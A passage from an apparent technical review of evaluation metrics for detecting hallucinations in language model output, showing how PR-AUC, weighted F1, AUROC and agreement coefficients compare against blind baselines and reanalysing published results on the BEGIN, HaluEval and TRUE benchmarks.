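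Averaging the precision-recall areas for the two classes removes the random baseline's dependence on prevalence. If the prevalence of hallucination is p, a random scorer gets p on the hallucinated class and 1 − p on the other, so the average is always 0.50. Kulkarni and colleagues give 0.50 as the random baseline for PR-AUC on all their datasets, which is right for a balanced dataset or for an average over both classes. For the hallucinated class alone, the baseline would be 0.83 on data where 83% of responses are hallucinated.

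### Weighted F1 on 100 responses

Weighted F1 starts from labels, so it needs no curve. It treats each class in turn as the one to detect, computes an F1 score for it, and averages the two in proportion to class size:

F1(c) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

weighted F1 = p · F1(hallucinated) + (1 − p) · F1(not hallucinated)

Take 100 responses, 83 of which people labelled hallucinated, and three rules that assign labels without reading anything.

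A coin flip flags half of each class as hallucinated, so recall is 0.50 for both classes. Precision is 0.83 for the hallucinated class and 0.17 for the other, which gives F1 scores of 0.624 and 0.254. Weighted F1 is 0.83 × 0.624 + 0.17 × 0.254 = 0.56.

Someone who knows that 83% of the examples are hallucinated could guess "hallucinated" at random 83% of the time. Precision and recall would then both be 0.83 for the hallucinated class and 0.17 for the other, so weighted F1 would be 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72.

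The constant rule labels every response hallucinated. On the hallucinated class, it has precision 0.83 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.907. Its F1 on the other class is 0 because it never predicts that class. Since that class has only 17% of the weight, the weighted F1 is still 0.75.

| Rule | Weighted F1 at prevalence p | 83 of 100 hallucinated | 50 of 100 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | p²/(p + ½) + (1 − p)²/(3/2 − p) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
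| Guess at the true frequencies | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 2p²/(1 + p) | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The ranking of the three rules depends on the dataset. The constant rule scores lowest on balanced data, but it scores higher than guessing at the true frequencies once the prevalence passes 1/√2 (about 71%). At 83%, no other fixed rate of random flagging scores higher than the constant rule.

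"Better than random" can therefore mean several things. On the 83% dataset, a metric with a weighted F1 of 0.65 beats a coin flip but loses to both of the other rules. Kulkarni and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.50 to 0.56 for weighted F1, which matches coin flips on datasets with these two prevalences. A coin flip is too easy to beat, so a better baseline is the best score available to someone who knows the prevalence but reads none of the responses, which is 0.75 on the first dataset and 0.50 on the second. The rule that scores 0.75 would be useless as a filter because it would throw away every response, so a metric with the same score has not shown by this measure that it is any more useful.

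A metric that scores no better than the constant rule may still be much more useful. For example, a metric might catch 58 of the 83 hallucinated responses and wrongly flag 3 of the other 17. It clearly separates the classes, since it flags 70% of the hallucinated responses and 18% of the others. Its F1 scores on the two classes are 0.806 and 0.50, which give a weighted F1 of 0.75, the same as the constant rule's. On a balanced dataset, with the same error rates, it would score 0.76, while the best guess would score 0.50. The metric's score barely changes between the two datasets, but its lead over guessing rises from zero to 0.26.

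### Why the two scores do not share a scale

This example metric's verdicts can also be plotted as a precision-recall curve, with "flag" as the high score and "pass" as the low one. Average precision is then 0.91 with hallucinated responses as the positive class, 0.33 with non-hallucinated responses as the positive class, and 0.62 averaged over both. The weighted F1 of the same 100 verdicts is 0.75. A table that lists one metric by PR-AUC and another by weighted F1 could therefore rank one above the other even if both gave the same verdicts.

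PR-AUC depends only on how a metric orders the responses, while weighted F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging them. Suppose a metric scores every hallucinated response above all the others, but its threshold is so low that it flags every response. Its PR-AUC is 1.0 and its weighted F1 is 0.75. Comparing a scoring metric with a labelling metric therefore requires putting them on one scale, usually by choosing a threshold for the scores.

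Kulkarni and colleagues converted scores to labels using whichever threshold gave the highest weighted F1 on the data, which can make a metric look better than it is. The search always includes the threshold that flags every response, so on the 83% dataset every metric gets a weighted F1 of at least 0.75, however poor its scores are. On one subset of BEGIN, three of their metrics ended up flagging all but a few responses.

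Searching for the best threshold also raises scores by chance. With four responses, two of them hallucinated, a random scorer is equally likely to produce any of six orderings of the labels. Always flagging the top two gives an average weighted F1 of 0.50. Choosing the best threshold for each ranking after seeing the labels raises the average to 0.67. With thousands of responses this gain shrinks, but the 0.75 floor remains. The LLM judge and the Critic output labels, so they don't benefit from a threshold search. For a fair comparison, the threshold should be chosen on separate data, or fixed beforehand, as Honovich and colleagues did for Q².

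### Precision-recall area or AUROC

The main alternative to PR-AUC is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of non-hallucinated responses that the metric flags). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one, with ties counting half. In the ten-response example, 20 of the 25 possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.80. A random scorer gets 0.50 at any prevalence.

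Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare. In their example, a classifier has recall 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on two sets of 20 items. Accuracy is 0.6 on both. With 10 positives, precision is also 0.6, but with 5 positives it drops to 0.33, so two out of three flagged items are false positives. AUROC does not reflect this drop, because recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one class.

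Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the relationship exactly. If r is the ratio of positives to negatives,

precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate / r)

The metric that detects 58 of 83 hallucinations has a precision of 0.95 on its own dataset. With the same error rates, its precision would be 0.80 on balanced data and 0.31 if only one response in ten were hallucinated. A metric tested on a benchmark full of hallucinations can therefore be much less precise when used on a system that rarely hallucinates. These estimates assume that only the share of hallucinated responses changes, but a better system's hallucinations may also be harder to detect.

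Williams describes two ways to remove the effect of prevalence from precision. The first is to recompute precision at a standard class ratio for every dataset. The second is *precision gain*, (precision − p)/((1 − p) × precision), where p is the prevalence. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect precision. The formula simplifies to 1 − (false positive rate / recall), which doesn't depend on prevalence. For the example metric, precision gain is 0.75 on all three datasets.

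Many researchers have gone further than Saito and Rehmsmeier and treated PR-AUC as generally better for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that researchers often repeat the claim without a citation, or credit it to papers that never made it. Their own analysis writes the two areas in parallel form:

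AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − p) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) is the share of negatives scoring above t, and F(t) is the share of all responses scoring above t. The two differ only in the constant 1 − p and the division by F(t). Few responses score above a high threshold, so F(t) is small and each mistake there counts for more.

In the ten-response ranking, swapping ranks 3 and 4 would correct one mistake near the top, and swapping ranks 7 and 8 would correct one lower down. Either swap would raise AUROC by 0.04, but the first would raise average precision by 0.05 and the second by less than 0.02.

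The better behaviour depends on how people will use the metric. PR-AUC suits reviewers who have time to check only the most suspicious responses, because it gives the most weight to errors near the top of the ranking, which waste that time. It is less suitable when missing a hallucination is the more serious error, because the hallucinations that received low scores then matter most and PR-AUC gives them the least weight. When metrics are compared with no particular use in mind, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value one correction over another, which favours AUROC.

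They also prove that when positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises PR-AUC most will lie in the group with more positives. The proof covers an extreme case, and they focus on fairness between groups of people, such as patients, but a benchmark that pools several chatbots has a similar structure. On BEGIN, PR-AUC may rise more when a metric improves on the systems that hallucinate often than when it improves on CTRL-Dialog, which hallucinates less.

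Hallucination benchmarks benefit from reporting AUROC alongside PR-AUC. Precision-recall curves are usually recommended when positives are rare, but in a dataset like BEGIN most examples are positive. At a prevalence of 0.83, random guessing gets a PR-AUC of about 0.83 and a perfect metric gets 1, so the scores of useful metrics all fall within that narrow range.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) report an extreme case of this in *CrossHallu*. They trained small detectors on the internal activity of language models, using labels from GPT-4o instead of people. For one model answering Arabic questions, the detector had a PR-AUC of 0.970 and an F1 of 0.978, but an AUROC of only 0.57. The F1 was identical in all six training runs. Flagging every answer would give exactly this F1 if 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated, so the detector was probably doing that. Alansari and colleagues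 attribute the high PR-AUC scores largely to class imbalance and rely mainly on AUROC.

### Balanced accuracy, correlation and chance-corrected agreement

Several other scores work directly on labels. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares that a metric gets right in each class. For a metric that outputs only labels, it equals AUROC. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the metric's labels and the human ones:

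MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

*Cohen's kappa* takes the observed agreement pₒ, subtracts the agreement pₑ expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In kappa, pₑ is the agreement expected if the metric and the people each assigned labels at random at their own rates. The example metric flags 61 responses and the people flag 83, so pₑ = 0.61 × 0.83 + 0.39 × 0.17 = 0.573. Observed agreement is 0.72, which makes kappa 0.34. *Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different chance term, pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two flagging rates. Here π is 0.72, pₑ is 0.403 and AC1 is 0.53.

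The table compares the example metric with the three blind rules on the same 100 responses. The values for the random rules are their expected scores in a large sample with the same prevalence.

| Score | Example metric | Always "hallucinated" | True frequencies | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (raw agreement) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
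| Average precision, hallucinated class | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC and balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.40 | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Balanced accuracy, MCC and kappa each give all three blind rules the same score, so on each measure "better than random" means beating that one score. Raw agreement and AC1 score the constant rule well above a metric that can tell the classes apart.

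Balanced accuracy depends heavily on the smaller class. With 17 non-hallucinated responses, changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by almost 3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a hallucinated one, so a few doubtful human labels can decide a close comparison. Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure precision at the dataset's actual prevalence. MCC uses all four counts, but it is undefined (zero divided by zero) for the constant rule, and its value still changes with prevalence. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's example, it falls from 0.20 to 0.17 between the two sets.

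Correcting for chance agreement can change a result considerably, as a validation of two LLM judges shows. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) extracted short descriptions of what a coding model was about to do from its internal activity, then asked the judges whether each description matched the code the model then wrote. The same arithmetic applies to hallucination detection. People labelled 130 descriptions and answered "yes" for 122 of them. GPT-5, the second judge, agreed with them on 122 of the 130 (93.8%), the same score it would have got by always answering "yes".

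Counts published by Sen Sharma and colleagues show that GPT-5 answered "yes" for 121 of the 122 descriptions that people accepted and for 7 of the 8 that they rejected. It therefore agreed with people on 122 of the 130 descriptions, the same number as a judge that always answered "yes". Because GPT-5 and the people both accepted nearly every description, the agreement expected by chance is 0.925, and kappa is (0.938 − 0.925)/(1 − 0.925) = 0.18. The study's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only slightly higher raw agreement, at 96.2%, but it correctly rejected 6 of the 8 and had a kappa of 0.69. The gap between the kappas depends on five descriptions, so it is weak evidence of how far apart the judges are.

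GPT-5's labels have an AC1 of 0.93, but so does a judge that always answers "yes" on these descriptions. AC1 therefore can't be used to tell whether a judge ever identifies the rare class, and judges are often tested to find that out. The argument for AC1 is that people and judges don't guess on easy cases, so a high rate of "yes" doesn't prove they agreed by luck, and kappa is too low when one label dominates. That can be a fair criticism of kappa.

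Kappa and AC1 agree when the classes are balanced, and their agreement can also mislead. Alansari and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by having an expert label 180 answers, half of which GPT-4o had called hallucinated. Raw agreement was 91.1%, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.82. The coefficients had to match because GPT-4o's labels were evenly split, which makes kappa's chance term one half however the expert labels the answers, and AC1's close to one half. The match is therefore not evidence that prevalence left the result undistorted, though Alansari and colleagues take it as confirmation. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rate in both classes and 95% of answers were hallucinated, raw agreement would still be 91%, but kappa would fall to 0.47 and AC1 would rise to 0.89.

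## Comparisons on existing labelled benchmarks

The cheapest way to test a metric is to run it on responses that already have labels. Researchers can then compare many metrics on thousands of responses without hiring an annotator, but they must accept every choice made in building each dataset.

### An early standard comparison

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested each new metric on a single task, and often reported only how well it ranked whole systems. *TRUE* converted the human faithfulness labels in 11 datasets to yes or no and tested 12 metrics against them. The datasets covered summaries, paraphrases, fact-checking claims and dialogue. The three dialogue datasets were the early release of BEGIN, 1,088 chatbot responses labelled for the Q² paper, and DialFact, which pairs claims from conversations with evidence from Wikipedia.

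The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.50. "T5 entailment" is an 11-billion-parameter entailment model. SummaC compares every sentence of the response with every sentence of the source, keeps the best entailment score for each response sentence, and averages those scores.

| Metric | BEGIN (early release) | Q² responses | DialFact | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
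| SummaC | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Q² (rebuilt with larger models) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the first three | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The average across datasets excludes two fact-checking datasets because SummaC was trained on one of them, which contains examples from the other. Three metrics perform best, and averaging their scores works better than using any one alone. In most cases where this combined score corrected a metric's mistake, the other two metrics were right.

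On BEGIN, word overlap and BERTScore beat all three of the leading metrics, although they do poorly almost everywhere else. A comparison using only BEGIN would therefore have led to recommending BERTScore. The researchers traced this result to vocabulary. Supported responses in BEGIN share many more words with their source than unsupported ones do, and the gap is wider than in the other datasets.

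### Six metrics on five datasets

Kulkarni and colleagues made a similar comparison three years later and included an LLM judge. They split BEGIN by corpus, which gave 2,950 responses from CMU-DoG, 3,805 from TopicalChat and 3,601 from Wizard of Wikipedia after they removed the generic ones. From HaluEval they took 10,000 dialogue responses and 10,000 answers to questions, half of them hallucinated. (They also generated new responses to study model size and decoding methods, but those have no human labels to agree with.)

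The Critic and the judge give labels, so their columns show weighted F1. The other four columns show PR-AUC.

| Dataset | Critic | LLM judge | UniEval consistency | Knowledge-BERTScore | Q² | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
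| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that only the LLM judge agrees with people consistently, with the ensemble a close second. They credit the Critic's good results on BEGIN to its training on dialogue, but note that it performs much worse on HaluEval. They find that Q² and Knowledge-BERTScore do well on some datasets and badly on others, and that UniEval's consistency evaluator does no better than chance. Overall, they conclude that no existing metric works for every task.

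The bottom row ranks the metrics on two different scales. An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six, with averages of 0.74 for the judge, 0.73 for the ensemble, 0.67 for the Critic, 0.66 for Knowledge-BERTScore, 0.57 for Q² and 0.54 for UniEval. On this measure, Q² drops from third place to fifth. Kulkarni and colleagues notice the contrast but do not explain it.

They also give no confidence intervals. Sampling error is minor within one dataset, since about 3,000 independent responses are enough to estimate a metric's accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. The choice of datasets matters more. Without the HaluEval dialogue set, the ensemble would lead the judge by about 0.05 in the table above.

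### The same results against blind guessing

Comparing these scores with blind guessing requires knowing the share of hallucinated responses in each dataset. The paper does not list this share for each BEGIN subset, but it can be inferred from the tables. On CMU-DoG, UniEval flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 responses as hallucinated. A metric that flags every response is correct only on the hallucinated ones, so UniEval's accuracy of 0.83 (which equals its weighted recall) is about the share of hallucinated responses. The same reasoning gives 0.82 for TopicalChat and 0.61 for Wizard of Wikipedia. The pooled share across the three subsets is 75%, which matches the published BEGIN labels after generic responses are removed.

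The prevalence of hallucination, the number of flags and the accuracy together determine a metric's confusion matrix. On TopicalChat, for example, about 3,130 responses were hallucinated and 675 were not. The judge flagged 1,993 and was right about 67% of all responses, so it must have flagged about 1,930 of the hallucinated responses and 60 of the others. The next table applies this calculation to every dataset. The published figures are rounded, so the percentages could be off by a few points. "Best blind score" is the highest weighted F1 that someone could get by knowing the prevalence but not reading any responses.

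| Dataset | Always "hallucinated" | Best blind score | Critic flags: hallucinated / not | Judge flags: hallucinated / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.75 | 0.75 | 97% / 91% | 84% / 21% |
| BEGIN, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.74 | 97% / 98% | 62% / 9% |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.47 | 0.53 | 80% / 13% | 70% / 12% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.33 | 0.50 | 93% / 81% | 90% / 42% |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.33 | 0.50 | 45% / 37% | 53% / 21% |

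On TopicalChat, the judge distinguishes hallucinated from supported responses better than the Critic does, although its weighted F1 is lower. The Critic's weighted F1 of 0.74 only ties the constant rule, and the judge's 0.71 falls below it. But the Critic flags 97% of hallucinated responses and 98% of supported ones, so it does not separate them at all, and its balanced accuracy is about 0.50. The judge misses more than a third of the hallucinations, but about 97% of the responses it flags are hallucinated, and its balanced accuracy is about 0.77. Weighted F1 ranks the Critic higher because the supported responses, where the Critic fails, are only 18% of the data.

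On Wizard of Wikipedia, both metrics clearly beat every blind rule, and the Critic does better than the other metric. This is the only one of the five datasets where the Critic is much use. It was trained on rewritten Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, so it may have learned patterns specific to that corpus. Training on dialogue cannot be the whole reason, because CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are dialogue too. Another possible reason is source length. Dziri and colleagues report that sources average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, and the metrics they tested did worse on the two corpora with long sources.

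The judge, by contrast, flags hallucinated responses at a much higher rate than other responses on all five datasets. The main conclusion of Kulkarni and colleagues therefore holds up, and on TopicalChat the evidence for it is better than their score suggests. The rest of the ranking does not hold up, because using the best blind rule on each dataset would give an average of 0.60, higher than both Q² and UniEval.

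### Precision-recall areas below chance

The PR-AUC columns are harder to interpret, because the paper does not state which class is positive or whether the area is averaged over both classes. It gives a random baseline of 0.50. If "hallucinated" is the positive class, the random baselines on BEGIN are actually 0.83, 0.82 and 0.61, and 11 of the 12 BEGIN figures are worse than random.

Some of them are close to the worst result that is mathematically possible. Even a ranking that puts every supported response above every hallucinated one earns some area, because most of the responses it eventually reaches are hallucinated. In a large dataset with prevalence p, the lowest possible average precision is

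minimum = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · ln(1 − p)

The minimum score is 0.64 for CMU-DoG, 0.63 for TopicalChat and 0.40 for Wizard of Wikipedia. UniEval scored 0.65, 0.65 and 0.43. A metric that could not tell the classes apart would score near the random baseline, which is well above these figures. A metric can only come this close to the minimum if it separates the classes well but ranks them in the wrong order.

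The most likely cause is an unreversed scale. UniEval, Knowledge-BERTScore and Q² all give high scores to consistent responses, so their scores must be reversed before they are evaluated as measures of hallucination. The ensemble has a similar problem because the direction of its factor is arbitrary. That would explain how the same method could score 0.65, almost the minimum, on two BEGIN subsets and 0.96 on the third.

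The earlier results from *TRUE* support this explanation for Wizard of Wikipedia, the corpus behind its BEGIN examples, on which BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.88. If a metric has that AUROC and its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes, reversing the scores at a prevalence of 0.61 gives an average precision of about 0.42. This is close to the 0.43 that Kulkarni and colleagues report for Knowledge-BERTScore.

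A reversed scale explains the results on the other two BEGIN subsets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, less well. Dziri and colleagues found that supported and unsupported responses in these subsets got nearly the same scores. A metric that barely separates the two would have an area near 0.83 whether or not its scale was reversed, so reversal alone does not explain Knowledge-BERTScore's 0.70 on CMU-DoG. Reversal is also not a general problem in the study, because most of the answers Q² flags on HaluEval are ones it should flag. The raw scores would show whether Knowledge-BERTScore's scale was reversed.

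Reporting scores for both classes would have avoided much of this uncertainty. Kang and colleagues did this for their biographies, and their best entailment metric beat random guessing on both. Its area was 0.65 for factual sentences, against 0.11 for random guessing, and 0.95 for non-factual ones, against 0.83.

### The "mirage" and the choice of threshold

Kulkarni and colleagues, whose paper's title calls hallucination detection a mirage, turned each metric's scores into labels and measured how often two metrics were right about the same responses. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore were both right more than 80% of the time because they flagged almost every response as hallucinated. UniEval flagged all but one response in each subset, and Knowledge-BERTScore flagged all but three on CMU-DoG and all but one on TopicalChat. Hallucinated responses make up 82% or 83%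 of the data, so two metrics that flag everything would both be right that often. UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore also overlap heavily with better metrics for the same reason.

The counts depend partly on the threshold that Kulkarni and colleagues chose, although the researchers take them as a sign that these metrics have a limited ability to capture hallucination. The metrics output scores, and the threshold, chosen to maximise weighted F1, classed nearly all of those scores as "hallucinated". On these two subsets, if a metric's scale is reversed, no threshold gives a higher weighted F1 than flagging everything.

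Wizard of Wikipedia provides a sharper test. At a prevalence of 0.61, flagging about 72% of responses at random gives a weighted F1 of 0.53, so a search for the best threshold should reach about 0.53 even if the scores are random. For Knowledge-BERTScore, the search reached only 0.47, by flagging 3,600 of 3,601 responses. If the search worked as described, the metric ranked responses worse than chance, which again suggests that its scale was reversed. Reversing the scores and rerunning the search would be a simple check. Until someone does this, the counts are weak evidence about what UniEval or Knowledge-BERTScore can detect.

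The results for Q² do not fit the stated rule at all. Its weighted F1 on CMU-DoG is 0.40, although flagging everything would have earned 0.75. On TopicalChat it is 0.51 against an available 0.74, and on Wizard of Wikipedia 0.45 against 0.47. Kulkarni and colleagues must have set this threshold in some other way, or made an error. The reconstructed counts also run in the wrong direction on all three subsets:

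| BEGIN subset | Hallucinated responses flagged by Q² | Supported responses flagged by Q² |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG | 32% | 56% |
| TopicalChat | 50% | 76% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 61% | 78% |

Dziri and colleagues ran Q² on the same benchmark and found that supported responses typically scored higher, as they should. But on CMU-DoG, swapping Q²'s labels would raise its weighted F1 from 0.40 to about 0.70, which is still lower than the score from giving every response the same label.

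### How HaluEval got its labels

The labels in the two HaluEval rows of the agreement table record what ChatGPT was told to write. No annotator labelled those responses, so the table's description of all its comparisons as agreement with human annotations is inaccurate for these two rows.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, started from existing datasets in which each question or conversation has a correct answer and a relevant passage. They gave all of this to ChatGPT and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". For a question about the political party of the man who opened a building in 1972, the correct answer was "Conservative" and ChatGPT wrote "Labour Party". It produced two wrong answers to each question, using two styles of prompt, and was then prompted to pick the more convincing one. The correct answer is labelled "not hallucinated", and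 the chosen wrong answer is labelled "hallucinated".

People did label another part of HaluEval, which contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general requests. Three people judged each response and agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.81. They marked 977 responses, or 19.5%, as hallucinated. Kulkarni and colleagues did not use this part.

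Labels made by instruction are cheap to produce and often right, since an answer that swaps one party for another is plainly false. But they depend on ChatGPT following its instructions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the answers still need quality control. Some of the instructions also stretch the meaning of hallucination. For questions, ChatGPT could contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, reason badly from the passage, or give an answer that was too general or too specific. The developers count 5,102 of the 10,000 question-answering examples as this last kind. If a model is asked which city a singer was born in, the answer "in Europe" is unhelpful, but it may well be both faithful to the passage and factually correct.

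The correct and hallucinated answers also come from different sources, the original datasets and ChatGPT respectively, so a metric can score well by picking up on wording or length. In the dialogue set, 8,330 of the 10,000 hallucinated replies replace a name with a similar one. In the developers' example, a reply credits Steven Spielberg with directing *The Dark Knight*. A metric that detects swapped names would do well on this set even if it missed the vaguer inventions that real chatbots produce.

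The judge also had a harder task than the other metrics. For HaluEval, Kulkarni and colleagues reused the benchmark's own prompts, and the published versions for questions and dialogue leave out the passage and instruct the judge to rely on "world knowledge". Q² and Knowledge-BERTScore compare the answer with a passage, so in the HaluEval rows they test faithfulness, while the judge tests factual correctness from memory. When Li and colleagues added retrieved facts, ChatGPT's accuracy at spotting hallucinated answers rose from 63% to 77% on questions, but only from 72% to 74% in dialogue. The judge's accuracy in Kulkarni and colleagues' test, 66% on questions and 74% on dialogue, is close to ChatGPT's without the facts. Its low score on questions may therefore come more from the prompt than from any weakness in LLM judges. The judge model, gpt-4o-mini, is also well behind current models,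 and a stronger one would recall more of the answers.

### Agreement between the metrics

If several metrics measure hallucination, they should agree with one another. Kulkarni and colleagues computed Spearman correlations, which compare how two metrics rank the same responses, and found mostly weak ones. Q² and Knowledge-BERTScore had a mild positive correlation on every dataset, but the metrics agreed to a significant degree only on Wizard of Wikipedia. The correlations were much the same for new responses generated from TruthfulQA and FaithDial. They conclude that each metric captures only part of the problem.

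Some of this weakness arises because the Critic and the judge passed different numbers of responses, which limits how strongly their yes-or-no labels can correlate. On TopicalChat, the Critic passed only 101 of 3,805 responses, while the judge passed 1,812. Even if the judge had passed every response that the Critic passed, the correlation would be only 0.17. The highest possible correlation is 0.32 on CMU-DoG and 0.88 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Kulkarni and colleagues remark that the Critic and the judge get similar agreement scores on CMU-DoG and Wizard of Wikipedia but correlate very differently with each other. These limits explain at least part of that difference.

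They also report a moderate negative correlation between UniEval and the judge on BEGIN, which may reflect agreement between the two. UniEval gives high scores to consistent responses, and the judge's positive label is "hallucinated". If the researchers coded the two in those directions, agreement would produce a negative correlation. The correlation would then be further evidence that UniEval's scale needed reversing before the comparison with human labels.

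Low correlation between metrics does not prove that any of them is bad. In *TRUE*'s comparison, the best three metrics made different mistakes, so their average did better than any one of them. That average was simpler than the ensemble of Kulkarni and colleagues, and safer in one respect. All three scores already ran from inconsistent to consistent, so the combined score could not reverse direction between datasets.

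### Limits of reusing labels

Fixed labels let researchers compare metrics on exactly the same responses, and they are especially useful for finding failures. The Critic flags nearly every response in TopicalChat, which is enough to show that it cannot serve as a general detector. A good result is weaker evidence, because it may depend on a peculiarity of the dataset, as BERTScore's did on BEGIN.

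Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, formalise this by writing a detector's score as S(d; B), a function of the detector d and the benchmark B. The benchmark includes its examples, the labelling rule, the unit labelled (a phrase, a claim or a whole response) and the scoring formula. Two scores are directly comparable only if these are sufficiently alike. By that standard, an average over BEGIN and HaluEval is hard to interpret, because it combines spontaneous errors with deliberately written ones and, for the judge, faithfulness with factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues likewise warn against comparing findings across benchmarks that define hallucination differently. Switching to another benchmark may not solve the problem, since Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed properties that such a benchmark should have and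 found none that had them all.

Older benchmarks also contain responses from older models. The responses in BEGIN come from systems built on GPT-2, T5 and BART, which often made obvious errors, such as naming Ringo Starr as the creator of Pokémon. A metric that catches those errors may miss the subtler errors of a current model, and reanalysing the old labels cannot show whether it does.

The labels may also be wrong. *TRUE* inspected 100 random examples from its datasets and judged 10 of the labels to be mistaken. Among 80 examples where all three of its best metrics disagreed with the label, it found 35 mistaken labels. A comparison that reuses labels without checking them counts the metrics' correct answers in such cases as errors, and these cases will make up a larger share of the apparent errors as metrics improve.

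## Studies that collect new human labels for model answers

Some researchers generate new answers and have people label them under one stated rule, because reanalysing an old benchmark can't change the criterion its annotators used or the models that wrote its responses. These studies are small because labelling is slow, but the researchers can choose what counts as a hallucination. They can also change one part of an automatic judge at a time while keeping the answers and human labels the same.

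### 900 answers labelled for factual correctness

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (short factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered all 300.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers, first comparing each with the dataset's reference answer, then using Wikipedia or a web search to check any claim the reference could not settle. The annotator marked 401 answers (45%) as hallucinated. The share was 72% on HotpotQA and about 30% on the other two datasets.

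A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271. Cohen's kappa was 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879. It was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690. All comparisons with automatic methods use only the first annotator's labels, even where the second annotator disagreed.

The study's two criteria can be written as formulas. Let *a* be the answer, *R* the set of reference answers and *c* a single claim. R ⊨ c means that the references give enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that they contradict it. Each rule gives 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

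y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific enough to verify and is false

One test question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The table shows both rules applied to four possible answers.

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | 1 | 1 |
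| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |

The human labels follow y_fact, which counts an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference, even when the answer is right and the reference is outdated or mistaken.

### Word overlap and entailment

Valjakka and colleagues compared the human labels with labels from ROUGE-L, BERTScore and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. They chose the thresholds for the two similarity metrics on two thirds of the answers and tested them on the remaining third. For the entailment model, they used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and also tried the best threshold they found on the full set.

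The table gives the average kappa over the three models' answers, and adds up the errors.

| Method | Kappa | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment, best threshold | 0.33 | 187 | 120 |

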